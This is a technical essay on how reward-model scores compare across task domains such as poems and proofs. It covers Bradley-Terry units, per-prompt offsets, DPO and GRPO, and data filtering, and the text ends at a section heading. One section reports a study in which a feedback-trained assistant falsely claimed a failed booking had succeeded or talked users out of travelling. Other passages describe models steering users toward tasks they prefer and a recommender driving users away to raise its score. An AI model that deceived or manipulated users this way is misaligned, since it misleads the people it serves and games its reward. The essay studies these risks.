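Comparing gains between tasks requires only a common unit. The Bradley-Terry model provides one, since a one-point lead in any domain means that 73% of choices favor the higher-scoring text. The difficulty is what that unit measures.

One way to derive the model is to suppose that judges perceive quality with random error. Let q_i be the true quality of text i and let b be the size of the error. Sun and colleagues show that, for a suitable bell-like distribution of errors (the Gumbel distribution), the chance of preferring i to j is

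σ((q_i − q_j)/b)

From comparisons, we can estimate only the difference in quality divided by b, the size of the judges' error. Doubling every quality and b leaves all the probabilities the same. Within a single domain where b is constant, this hardly matters, since b just sets the unit. But if judges are noisier about poems than about proofs, the two domains have different units, and we can't detect the difference from comparisons within each domain.

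In the example, a 60/40 split put the poems 0.41 apart and 99% agreement put the proofs 4.60 apart. Suppose poems and proofs share a true scale of quality. If the error is 1 in both domains, the step from the invalid proof to the valid one is about eleven times the step from poem B to poem A. If the error is 20 for poems and 1 for proofs, the poems differ by 8.1 units and the proofs by 4.6, so the step between the poems is larger. Both accounts predict the same choices.

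The larger gap therefore reflects stronger agreement, not greater worth, and people can agree almost unanimously about something trivial. If 99 of 100 judges prefer a proof with its title spelled correctly to the same proof with the title misspelled, the correction adds 4.60 points, as much as turning an invalid proof into a valid one. A new ending that transforms a poem for 60 readers and spoils it for the other 40 would add 0.41.

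Judges choose correctly more often when they are more skilled or when the responses vary more in quality, and the rate of correct choices doesn't show which is the cause. Sun and colleagues work out a case in which the qualities of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. The rate then depends on the judges' ability to tell qualities apart multiplied by the spread of the qualities. About 67.5% of choices are correct when this product is 1 and about 77.8% when it is 2, whether the skill or the spread has doubled. Proof judgements may therefore be reliable because a checkable standard makes judging easy, or because the proofs differ enormously in quality.

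Noise can also vary within a domain. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus attention times the difference in reward. "Reward" here means the verdict a judge would reach after careful thought. A nearly even split can then mean that two responses are close in value, or that they differ greatly but few judges notice. If a proof contains one subtle false step, hurried readers may split evenly between it and a correct proof, and the Bradley-Terry gap will be near zero even though the difference is important. The gaps between proofs can therefore be too small as well as too large.

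More votes of the same kind don't separate attention from reward, because every vote depends on the same combination of the two. Xing proves that any proposed rewards can fit any set of choice probabilities if the default tendencies can vary freely from pair to pair. Even when the attention is known and there are no default tendencies, the minimum number of votes needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes.

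Information about how strong each preference is might help. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on signs of strength, such as how quickly a person chose or how many people agreed. The method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and fits the gaps in score to that ranking. In a data set with four judgements per pair, using agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Using response times did not help.

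These signals can improve the scores without giving poems and proofs a common unit of worth. A person may need longer to choose between two proofs than between two haiku because proofs take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues handle such problems by ranking comparisons only within groups where the signal means the same thing, for instance among choices by one person. If poems and proofs fall into separate groups, the method never ranks a gain in one against a gain in the other. Ranking them together by agreement would do so, but agreement is the quantity that caused the difficulty.

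### Why a reward model gives an answer anyway

The free offsets above arise when a table holds a separate score for every text. A reward model is a single function for all prompts, so it will score a poem and a proof whether or not the data connect them. It can also score a response that was never compared with another. It computes the score from the response's features, so if poems and proofs share a feature, what the model learned about it in one domain can affect scores in the other.

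A linear model shows how this works. It computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, and the likelihood of a choice depends on the difference

r(winner) − r(loser) = w₁(f₁ of winner − f₁ of loser) + w₂(f₂ of winner − f₂ of loser) + …

Suppose a feature "is a proof" equals 1 for proofs and 0 for poems. If both responses to a prompt are proofs, the feature's values differ by 1 − 1 = 0, and if both are poems, they differ by 0 − 0 = 0. The feature therefore drops out of every term of the likelihood, so its weight, which is the offset between proofs and poems, could be −50 or 50 without affecting the fit.

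The weight's value then depends on the training method. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the differences in its feature. For this weight those differences are all zero, so it keeps its initial value. A ridge penalty shrinks it to zero. A neural network computes its own features from shared parameters, so training on poem pairs can also change the scores of proofs relative to poems. Two training runs with different random starting values can rank every pair in the data the same way but differ in whether they score a poem above a proof.

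Even with a weight of zero on "is a proof", how a proof scores against a poem depends on how the other features are coded. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for clarity, 0.2 for imagery, and 0.5 for rigor. Poems have no rigor score and proofs have no imagery score, and the model counts these as 0. A poem with 6 for clarity and 8 for imagery gets 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4. A proof with 6 for clarity and 9 for rigor gets 1.8 + 4.5 = 6.3. If the rigor of proofs is instead measured as points above a pass mark of 8, the proof's 9 becomes 1. The differences between proofs stay the same, so training on comparisons within each task learns the same weights. But the proof's score falls to 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, below the poem's.

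Clarity also connects the domains, because it varies among both poems and proofs, and both kinds of data help to estimate its weight. If the model applies a weight of 0.3 across domains, a proof with 9 for clarity gains 1.8 points over a poem with 3, other things being equal. This assumes that a point of clarity means the same in a poem as in a proof, which the data can only partly test. If clarity strongly affects choices between proofs but hardly affects choices between poems, a model with a separate clarity weight for each domain will fit better than a model with one weight. Equal weights would show that clarity sways the judges equally in the two domains, but they wouldn't show that it is worth as much in a poem as in a proof, or determine the offset between the domains.

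Shared features carry useful information between kinds of task. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward model on each of four data sets, using 10,000 preference pairs per set and features from an existing language model. They tested all four models on general instruction-following pairs from one of those sets, UltraFeedback, with labels from a separate reward model. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82.2% of the time. The two trained mainly on safety comparisons were right 74.0% and 74.8% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

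Every test pair, however, consisted of two responses to the same prompt. A model could add 100 to its score for every response to one prompt and keep the same accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues' measure of how well the training comparisons cover the test data also counts only variation among responses to one prompt. Good coverage by this measure is evidence that a model will correctly order two new poems, but not a poem and a proof.

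### What the convergence theorem guarantees

A theorem by Sun and colleagues seems to show that comparisons can fix the offset between poems and proofs. It concerns a reward model that takes an *embedding*, a list of d numbers that represents a prompt together with a response. They conclude that, with enough comparisons, the model's reward converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. If that constant is the same for all prompts, the offset is fixed.

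The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward exists, and it is a smooth function of the embedding.
- Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the probabilities of the compared pairs are not too often close to 0 or 1.
- The reward model is a standard feed-forward network with bounded weights, most of them zero, and a size that suits the amount of data.
- Training ends close to the best fit that such a network can achieve.

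The average error in the predicted probabilities then shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows, and so does the error in reward differences over a large part of the embedding space.

The average is taken over pairs of the kind that judges compared. The framework allows the two responses to answer different prompts, and Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons. But if the data contain only same-prompt pairs, the theorem controls only same-prompt differences in reward. Suppose the embeddings of poems and of proofs lie in separate regions. If we add to the true reward a smooth function that is 0 throughout the poem region and 1 throughout the proof region, the new reward is also smooth and predicts the same choice for every same-prompt pair. If the added function rises gradually enough to meet the theorem's smoothness limit, both rewards satisfy all the assumptions, so the theorem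 doesn't establish which one training will approach. A single constant applies across the regions only if comparisons, or further assumptions about the reward function, connect them.

The guarantee is also weak for realistic amounts of data. The main factor in the error bound shrinks more slowly with added data when the embedding is longer. With 100 numbers per embedding and fairly favorable values for the other constants (a smoothness of 2, and the strongest limit on extreme probabilities that the theorem covers), halving that factor takes about 67 million times as many comparisons. Actual errors may shrink much faster, since this is only an upper bound. A small error in a probability near 1 also causes a large error in the reward. The same error in probability moves the estimated gap about 24 times as much at 99% agreement as at 60%, so the large gaps typical of proofs are the hardest to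 estimate. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

Kaufmann and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion in *ResponseRank*. For a reward model that works on features, they consider comparisons meaningful only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data. In their example, a data set compares poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, so "cross-domain utility comparison is not grounded". They add that their method has the same limitation, though information about preference strength may help constrain the scores when data are scarce.

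### When no score fits

So far the choices have allowed too many scores. They can also allow none. For any three texts with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the differences around the triangle cancel:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₁) = 0

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two texts' scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other, so the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons must add up to zero. Xing proves that this *cycle condition* is also sufficient for such scores to exist. One text gets the score 0, and each other text gets the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from the first text to it. If every cycle sums to zero, all chains to the same text give the same score.

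The condition can fail even when the majorities form a consistent ranking. In an example based on one of Xing's, 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, so the majorities rank A first, B second and C third. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, and adding them from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores put B above A, even though 60% of judges prefer A to B.

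Real votes violate the condition slightly. Xing took 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairs of models and used a method from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared size, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically clear but small, so a single score per model loses little. Xing warns that pooling votes from different people and prompts can itself create cycles.

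Comparisons among poems and comparisons among proofs can each satisfy the cycle condition perfectly and still leave the offset between poem and proof scores undetermined, because no cycle includes both a poem and a proof. Comparisons between a single poem and a single proof give an estimate of the offset, but they create no new cycle, so they can't test whether a common scale exists.

Comparing a second pair across the domains tests whether one set of scores can fit all the judgments. In the example of two poems and two proofs, suppose judges split evenly between poem A and the valid proof, and again between poem B and the invalid proof, perhaps because they find neither text better in either pair. These even splits would make the gap between the poems equal to the gap between the proofs, but judges agree far more about the proofs, so no scores fit exactly. Going from poem A to poem B, then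 to the invalid proof, the valid proof and back to poem A, the log-odds are 0.41, 0, −4.60 and 0, which sum to −4.19 rather than zero. With equal numbers of votes on all four pairs, the best-fitting scores predict that 72% of judges will prefer poem A to poem B, rather than the observed 60%, and that 87% will prefer the valid proof to the invalid one, rather than 99%. They also predict that 62% will prefer the valid proof to poem A and that 62% will prefer poem B to the invalid proof, rather than 50% in each case.

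## When does training depend on comparing poems with proofs?

Comparing poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs doesn't determine the offset between poem scores and proof scores. Much of training doesn't need that offset. As long as neither the model nor its scores affect which prompts it gets, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. The size of a point in each domain still matters, and the offset matters too once scores influence which tasks the model works on.

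### A prompt's offset drops out

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability, and r(x, y) for the reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, training tries to maximize, for each prompt,

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Both sums run over all possible responses. The first is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two differ more.

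If we add a constant c(x) to every score for the prompt, the first sum rises by c(x), because the probabilities add up to 1. The second sum stays the same, so every policy gains the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

The formula for the best policy shows the same cancellation. Zhao derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

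r(x, y) − β(ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response to the prompt, the logarithm equals r(x, y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy gives each response y to a prompt x the probability π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the offset cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

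"Direct Preference Optimization" solves the formula for the optimal policy π* for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). Its method, DPO, uses this to train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The unknown term β ln Z(x) cancels because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. The trained policy's probabilities therefore imply a gap in reward between two poems for one prompt, but contain no information about the offset between a poem prompt and a proof prompt.

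The formula assumes that nothing restricts the policy's probabilities. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the equivalence between DPO and reward-based training can fail when the policy is limited, as any real network is. The argument from the average reward doesn't have this weakness, because an offset adds the same amount for every policy, including every policy that a small network can represent.

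Many training runs have no KL penalty and simply follow the gradient of the average reward. Since ∇π = π∇ln π, this gradient is

∇ Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇ln π(y|x)

Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the average policy gradient by −b Σ π(y|x) ∇ln π(y|x) = −b ∇Σ π(y|x). This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the response therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and so does an offset, which is a baseline with the opposite sign.

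Each response's own reward is part of the group mean, so the mean is not quite independent of the response. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless. Subtracting the mean reward of all G responses in a group gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other G − 1 and multiplying the difference by (G − 1)/G. For a group of four, that only makes each step a quarter shorter.

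Without a baseline, an offset still cancels on average but makes training noisier. For example, a policy might have one parameter, the log-odds of writing a valid proof, and a success rate of 25%. A valid proof, scored 1, contributes 0.75 to the update, and an invalid one, scored 0, contributes nothing, so the average contribution is 0.1875. If we add 10 to both scores, a valid proof contributes 8.25 and an invalid one −2.5. The average is still 0.1875, but the standard deviation of one sample's contribution rises from 0.32 to 4.65. Subtracting the group mean removes both the offset and the extra noise.

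A developer who trains responses to a given set of prompts therefore never has to decide whether a poem is better than a proof.

### The unit stays

Doubling all the poem scores has the same effect on poems as halving β, because it turns exp(r/β) into exp(2r/β), which equals exp(r/(β/2)).

Suppose a prompt has two possible poems, scored 6 and 8, and the reference model writes the better one 10% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the better poem's odds of 1 to 9 by e², which raises its probability to 45%. If the judge marks out of 20 instead of 10, the scores become 12 and 16, the factor is e⁴, and the probability is 86%. Halving β instead would have the same effect. According to Zhao, the policy stays close to the reference model as β grows and concentrates on the responses with the highest reward as β approaches zero. The scoring unit determines where the policy for poems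 falls between these extremes.

Some developers change β during training. *EXPO* (2026) argues that one fixed value cannot suit both the problems a model mostly solves and those it mostly fails, and multiplies β by a factor that depends on the model's accuracy on the current batch. A similar method could give poems and proofs different penalties. If each domain had its own model, the developer could set these penalties without comparing poems with proofs, by deciding how much drift from the reference model to accept for a better poem and, separately, for a better proof.

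When one model handles both domains, the scale for poem marks also affects how much weight poems get relative to proofs. Suppose a shared parameter t ranges from 0 to 1, the average poem mark is 8 − 4t², and the rate of valid proofs is 2t − t². Raising t makes the proofs better and the poems worse. With equal numbers of prompts, the sum of the two averages is largest at t = 0.2, where poems average 7.84 and 36% of proofs are valid. If the judge gives the same verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the sum is largest at t = 0.71, where poems average 5.96 on the old scale and 92% of proofs are valid.

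Tasks scored in the same units can still influence training unequally, because some move the parameters more than others. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on code, arithmetic puzzles, competition mathematics and financial questions, sampling each task equally often. The squared length of the gradient for code was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a second experiment with three mathematical tasks, the squared length for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others. At that maximum, the gradient itself was about 5.7 times as long, so the model trained on arithmetic as if at 5.7 times the learning rate.

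Code had some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest in the second half of training, so larger improvements can't justify their larger gradients. When Wu and colleagues drew tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons across models and task sets. Within a task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but the same advantage produced much smaller gradients in mathematics than in financial questions. Putting poems and proofs on one reward scale would therefore not be enough to give a point of reward the same influence in both.

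### When even the unit would drop out

With unlimited capacity and no KL penalty, the unit wouldn't matter either. The policy could set its responses to each prompt independently, so the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response. Multiplying all of a prompt's scores by a positive number doesn't change which response scores highest. In the example above, this policy could behave as if t were 0 for poems and 1 for proofs.

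Real models share parameters between domains, and training stops long before either domain reaches its best possible score. How much each domain has improved by then depends partly on the size of its training steps, which is affected by the unit of its score. Wu and colleagues point out that tasks with large gradients can force developers to lower the learning rate for the whole run, which leaves the other tasks undertrained.

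The model also learns only from the responses it samples. If 5% of its proofs are valid, a group of four contains no valid proof 81% of the time. All the advantages are then zero, so giving proofs a larger reward unit doesn't help. A judge using a ten-point scale will usually find some difference among four poems, so their advantages usually aren't all zero.

Developers also would not want to push an imperfect reward to its limit. Zhao gives the example of annotators who prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model can learn from this that length is good, and a policy trained against it for long enough produces answers too long to be useful. Developers guard against this by stopping early or keeping a KL penalty, and either one makes the result of training depend on the reward's unit again.

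### Filtering data and spending compute

Offsets matter again when responses to different prompts are ranked together. Developers often generate a large pool of responses and keep those with the highest scores for further training. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lists which uses of a reward model are affected if all the scores for one prompt shift by the same amount. The shift doesn't affect which of several responses to that prompt is picked as best, or how two policies compare on identical prompts. It does affect which responses are kept when developers take the top fraction of a mixed pool or accept every response above a single threshold.

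In the batch from the first section, the poems scored 5, 6, 8 and 5 and the proofs 0, 1, 0 and 0. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring half of the pool keeps all four poems and throws away the only valid proof. If we add 10 to every proof score, the filter keeps all four proofs, three of them invalid, and throws away the best poem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that changing such offsets can lower the quality of the selected data even though the ranking within each prompt stays the same.

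Keeping the best half of the responses to each prompt avoids comparing poems with proofs, but if every poem is good and every proof is bad, the filter still discards half the poems and keeps half the proofs.

Comparing models can raise the same difficulty. If one model answers mostly poem prompts and another mostly proof prompts, the difference in their average scores includes the offset between the domains. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried 20 ways of giving five models different mixtures of prompts, and each time ranked the models by average score. In 0 to 12 of the 20 cases, depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the one based on all the prompts.

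A developer might also use extra computing power where the model does badly, for example by sampling more responses to prompts with low average scores. If poems average 6 and proofs average 0.25, the proofs get all the extra samples, but if 10 is added to every proof score, the poems get them instead.

Spending the extra compute where it will help most requires comparing gains instead. One version of this problem arises in *self-play*, where a proposer, often the same model in another role, writes tasks for the model to solve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that rewarding the proposer only when the solver succeeds encourages trivial tasks, and rewarding it only when the solver fails encourages unsolvable ones. If the proposer could also choose the domain and earned the solver's raw score, it would learn to propose poems.

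*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for the solver's expected progress. The reward is higher when the gradient from a proposed task is closer in direction to the gradient from a reference set of tasks. An offset has no effect on the average gradient, so this method doesn't need to compare levels. But the reference set determines which progress counts. In the coding experiments it is a fixed set of problems with known solutions, so a task that improved only the solver's poems would earn nothing. A developer who put both poems and proofs in the reference set would have to decide how much weight to give each.

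Without such a reference, it is hard to propose good open-ended tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that success rates can calibrate the difficulty of checkable tasks, but difficulty remains ill-defined in open domains. Proposers also tend to produce clean, familiar tasks rather than demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

### An assistant that offers a poem or a proof

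Suppose a user asks for something to read at the opening of a mathematics seminar. The assistant offers either a poem or a proof, and the user accepts whatever it offers. The assistant then writes the text and receives a score. Its poems average 6 and its proofs average 0.25.

If the assistant offers a poem with probability q, its average score is

6q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 5.75q

This rises with q, so training teaches the assistant always to offer a poem. Now add 10 to every proof score, valid or invalid. The average becomes

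6q + 10.25(1 − q) = 10.25 − 4.25q

The average reward falls as q rises, so training teaches the assistant to always offer a proof. The offset no longer cancels because it adds 10(1 − q) to the average, an amount that depends on the policy. The table shows the advantages when the assistant starts by offering each kind of text half the time.

| | Original scores | 10 added to every proof score |
|---|---|---|
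| Average score before training | 3.125 | 8.125 |
| Advantage of offering a poem | +2.875 | −2.125 |
| Advantage of offering a proof | −2.875 | +2.125 |
| Advantage of a valid proof over the average proof | +0.75 | +0.75 |

Only the offer is reversed. The last row doesn't change, so once the assistant has offered a proof, it learns to write proofs exactly as before.

Subtracting each domain's average score would give both offers an average advantage of zero, so the assistant would learn nothing about which to make, even if nearly everyone at seminars wanted a poem. In GRPO, if the trainer samples whole conversations from the same opening request, poems and proofs share one mean, and the offset between their scores determines which offer the assistant learns to make. If the trainer forms groups only after the offer, subtracting each group's mean removes the offset, but training then gives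 no signal about which offer to make. A useful signal would have to come from a standard that covers both texts, such as whether the organizers read them out.

Training depends on comparing poems with proofs when the same prompt can produce both. For the prompt "Write something beautiful about infinity", one group of samples may contain poems and proofs. Adding 10 to every proof's reward then favors the proofs over the poems instead of raising all the rewards equally. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes the underlying mechanism. The model chooses each token given all the text so far, so changing the policy changes which texts it will have to continue. Within a single response, a first word that begins a poem leads to different later choices than one that begins a proof.

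In longer conversations, the user's replies become part of that text. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out a standard formal model in which the state is the full conversation history and the reward can depend on the user's next message. If the assistant's replies affect whether the user goes on to ask for a poem or a proof, the assistant's average score depends on the offset between poem scores and proof scores.

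### Do models steer towards some tasks?

A model can only exploit an offset in this way if training can teach it to influence which task comes next. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports that it can, in two-turn conversations with simulated users. In one setting, the user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Admitting the error tended to earn bad feedback. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel. The second tactic changes the task to one that the assistant can complete. But all the feedback was on a single scale, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two domains have mismatched scores.

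Current models also prefer some tasks to others when they can choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start on the one they picked. Nearly all preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments. Models would typically choose the most popular kind of question over the least popular 97% of the time. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They were more likely to choose the shorter of two versions of a task if it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

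Wang and colleagues warn that models with such preferences may steer conversations towards the tasks they prefer. They do not trace the preferences to reward scales and argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of them, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The preferences also depend on the role a model plays. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model acting as a mathematician ranked mathematical problems among its favorite tasks and a piece of fiction among its least favorite. These experiments show that models have preferences they could act on if they controlled their own workload, but not that a badly chosen offset has ever changed what a deployed model offers.

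### Policies that change their own prompts

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the general problem before chatbots were common. They define *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behavior causes. Their main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

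They call an incentive *present* if the behavior would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training. A recommender that learns only from the current click gets no signal about how its choices affect who visits later, so the incentive to influence who visits can be present but not revealed.

One of their tests is a repeated game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but earns it a full point in the next round. An agent that learns only from the current round's reward should never cooperate, and with an ordinary learning algorithm, agents almost never did. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated.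 Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but the outer loop selected agents whose earlier cooperation had raised their later rewards.

In a simulated news service, the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but the mix of users changed faster and their interests drifted further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, greatly reduced the effect in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news service.

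A developer can create such an outer loop without meaning to. Suppose two versions of an assistant write equally good poems, with an average score of 6, and equally good proofs, with an average score of 0.25. Version A gets equally many requests for poems and proofs. Version B discourages people who want proofs, and half of them leave, so two thirds of its remaining requests are for poems. Version A averages 3.13 and version B averages 4.08, so a developer who picks the higher average keeps B. Adding 10 to every proof score changes the averages to 8.13 for A and 7.42 for B, and the developer keeps A. If the developer tests both versions on the same prompts, the two versions tie on either scale.

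Prompts change over time in real use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studied the effect of such changes by training 81 models on a total of 4.68 million prompts and evaluating them on 57,600 more. But it treated the changes as natural variation across time, place and groups of users, and didn't measure how much the models contributed to them. Measuring that would require giving similar users different versions of an assistant and tracking what they ask for later.

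### Which uses need which comparison

Some uses of the score require comparing levels across poems and proofs, but not gains. A filter that keeps the top third of a pool depends only on the order of the scores, so it matters whether a poem is better than a proof but not by how much. Choosing which task to offer requires comparing both levels and gains, because it depends on average scores, which reflect the distances between scores as well as their order.

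| Use of the scores | Compares levels across domains? | Compares gains across domains? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | no | no |
| Keeping the best half of the responses to each prompt | no | no |
| Training separate models for poems and proofs | no | no |
| Training one model on a fixed mix of prompts | no | yes |
| Comparing two models on the same mix of prompts | no | yes, if each is better in one domain |
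| Spending compute where training helps most | no | yes |
| Rewarding a task proposer for the solver's progress | no | yes |
| Keeping the top third of a mixed pool | yes | no |
| Accepting every response above one threshold | yes | no |
| Spending compute where average scores are low | yes | yes |
| Comparing models that answered different prompts | yes | yes |
| Letting an assistant choose which task to offer | yes | yes |
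| Training on conversations that the assistant can steer | yes | yes |

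## Do existing reward models score different tasks on one scale?

A reward model trained on comparisons within each prompt would fit its data equally well whatever average score it gave each prompt. Yet the averages from real reward models follow a pattern. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) predicted them from the prompt alone in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*.

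### Why are average scores predictable?

The researchers drew 1,000 prompts from each of four categories: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code. Five language models each answered every prompt 32 times, and a reward model scored the answers. The researchers averaged each language model's 32 scores for each prompt. They then fitted a linear model on half of the prompts to predict these averages from an embedding of the prompt alone, and tested it on the other half.

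For one reward model, OpenAssistant-RM, the linear model's predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average scores, depending on which language model had written the answers. Within a single category, they explained less of the variation, with 26% to 50% for code and 19% to 34% for mathematics. The linear model had therefore probably learned, in part, the typical score of each category.

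Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two possible causes, which they call speculation. Training data usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so using one scale for all of them may help a reward model generalize to new prompts. Or some responses, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt, which gives the prompts something in common. Refusals would act as a shared zero for poems and proofs if they all scored about the same. The comparisons don't require that, since a refusal only has to score below a better answer to the same prompt.

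The linear model could predict average scores even if they weren't comparable across tasks. If 10 were added to every proof score, the model could learn to predict the higher scores, because the embedding reveals which prompts ask for proofs. The researchers also used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model likely to earn the highest reward. This worked better than choosing the model with the best average in the prompt's category, but it only compares predictions for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of them wouldn't change the choice.

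### What the standard tests leave out

The usual tests of reward models can't detect whether scores in different domains are on different scales. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. In five of them, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad responses to the same prompt. The sixth contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. It tests whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. The benchmark never compares scores across domains, and its final score is the plain average of the domain results. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores in one domain, or multiplying them by a positive constant, therefore wouldn't change the final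 score.

Researchers who have looked for differences of scale have often found them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares reward models on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Even on this one question, the models' scores differ greatly in scale and range, so a score of 5 means little unless you know which model gave it.

Scales can also differ because developers chose different scoring rules. *REGEN* (2026), which reuses training data from specialist models to train a generalist, reports stored rewards that bunch at −1 and 1 for mathematics but spread between 0 and 1 for code. A wrong mathematical answer therefore scores one point below a program that fails every test, and correcting it gains two points, while fixing the program gains at most one.

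### Selecting the best responses from a shared pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested comparability across prompts more directly, by putting responses to many prompts into one pool. Their main pool contains four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public data set in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model scores all 1,512 responses, and the researchers keep the 454 with the highest scores (30%). They then judge the selection by its average human rating.

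A random choice would average 2.83, and choosing by the human ratings would average 3.73. The sets that six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters selected averaged 3.20 to 3.33, which is 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over chance.

To find out how much of this came from comparisons between prompts, the researchers had two small language models write twelve more responses to each prompt. They then subtracted the average score of those twelve from the score of every response to the same prompt in the pool. This *centering* keeps the order of the responses to each prompt but changes how they rank against responses to other prompts.

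Centering can lower the average quality of the selected responses. Suppose the four responses to one prompt deserve scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, the four responses to another deserve 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly. Keeping the top half of the pool selects all four responses to the first prompt, which average 3.5. Subtracting each prompt's mean changes the scores to 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 for the first prompt and 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the second. The top half then contains two responses to each prompt, and their original scores average 2.75.

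Centering made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 rating points. For the model with the largest loss, it replaced half of the selected responses, which had an average rating of 3.31, with responses that averaged 2.65. Three of the six models were trained only on pairwise preferences, which don't determine the average score for each prompt, yet they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their average scores for each prompt must still have contained some information about quality.

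Centering also lowered quality on a different measure, the share of selected responses that followed the prompt's instructions. On 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, that share fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

The reward models were still much better at ordering responses to one prompt than at deciding how many to keep from each. Keeping each model's order within prompts but choosing the best possible number from each prompt would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order as well would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06. Both gains are partly noise, because they treat the human ratings as exact even though each response had only one rater.

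### Why the averages can be both useful and misleading

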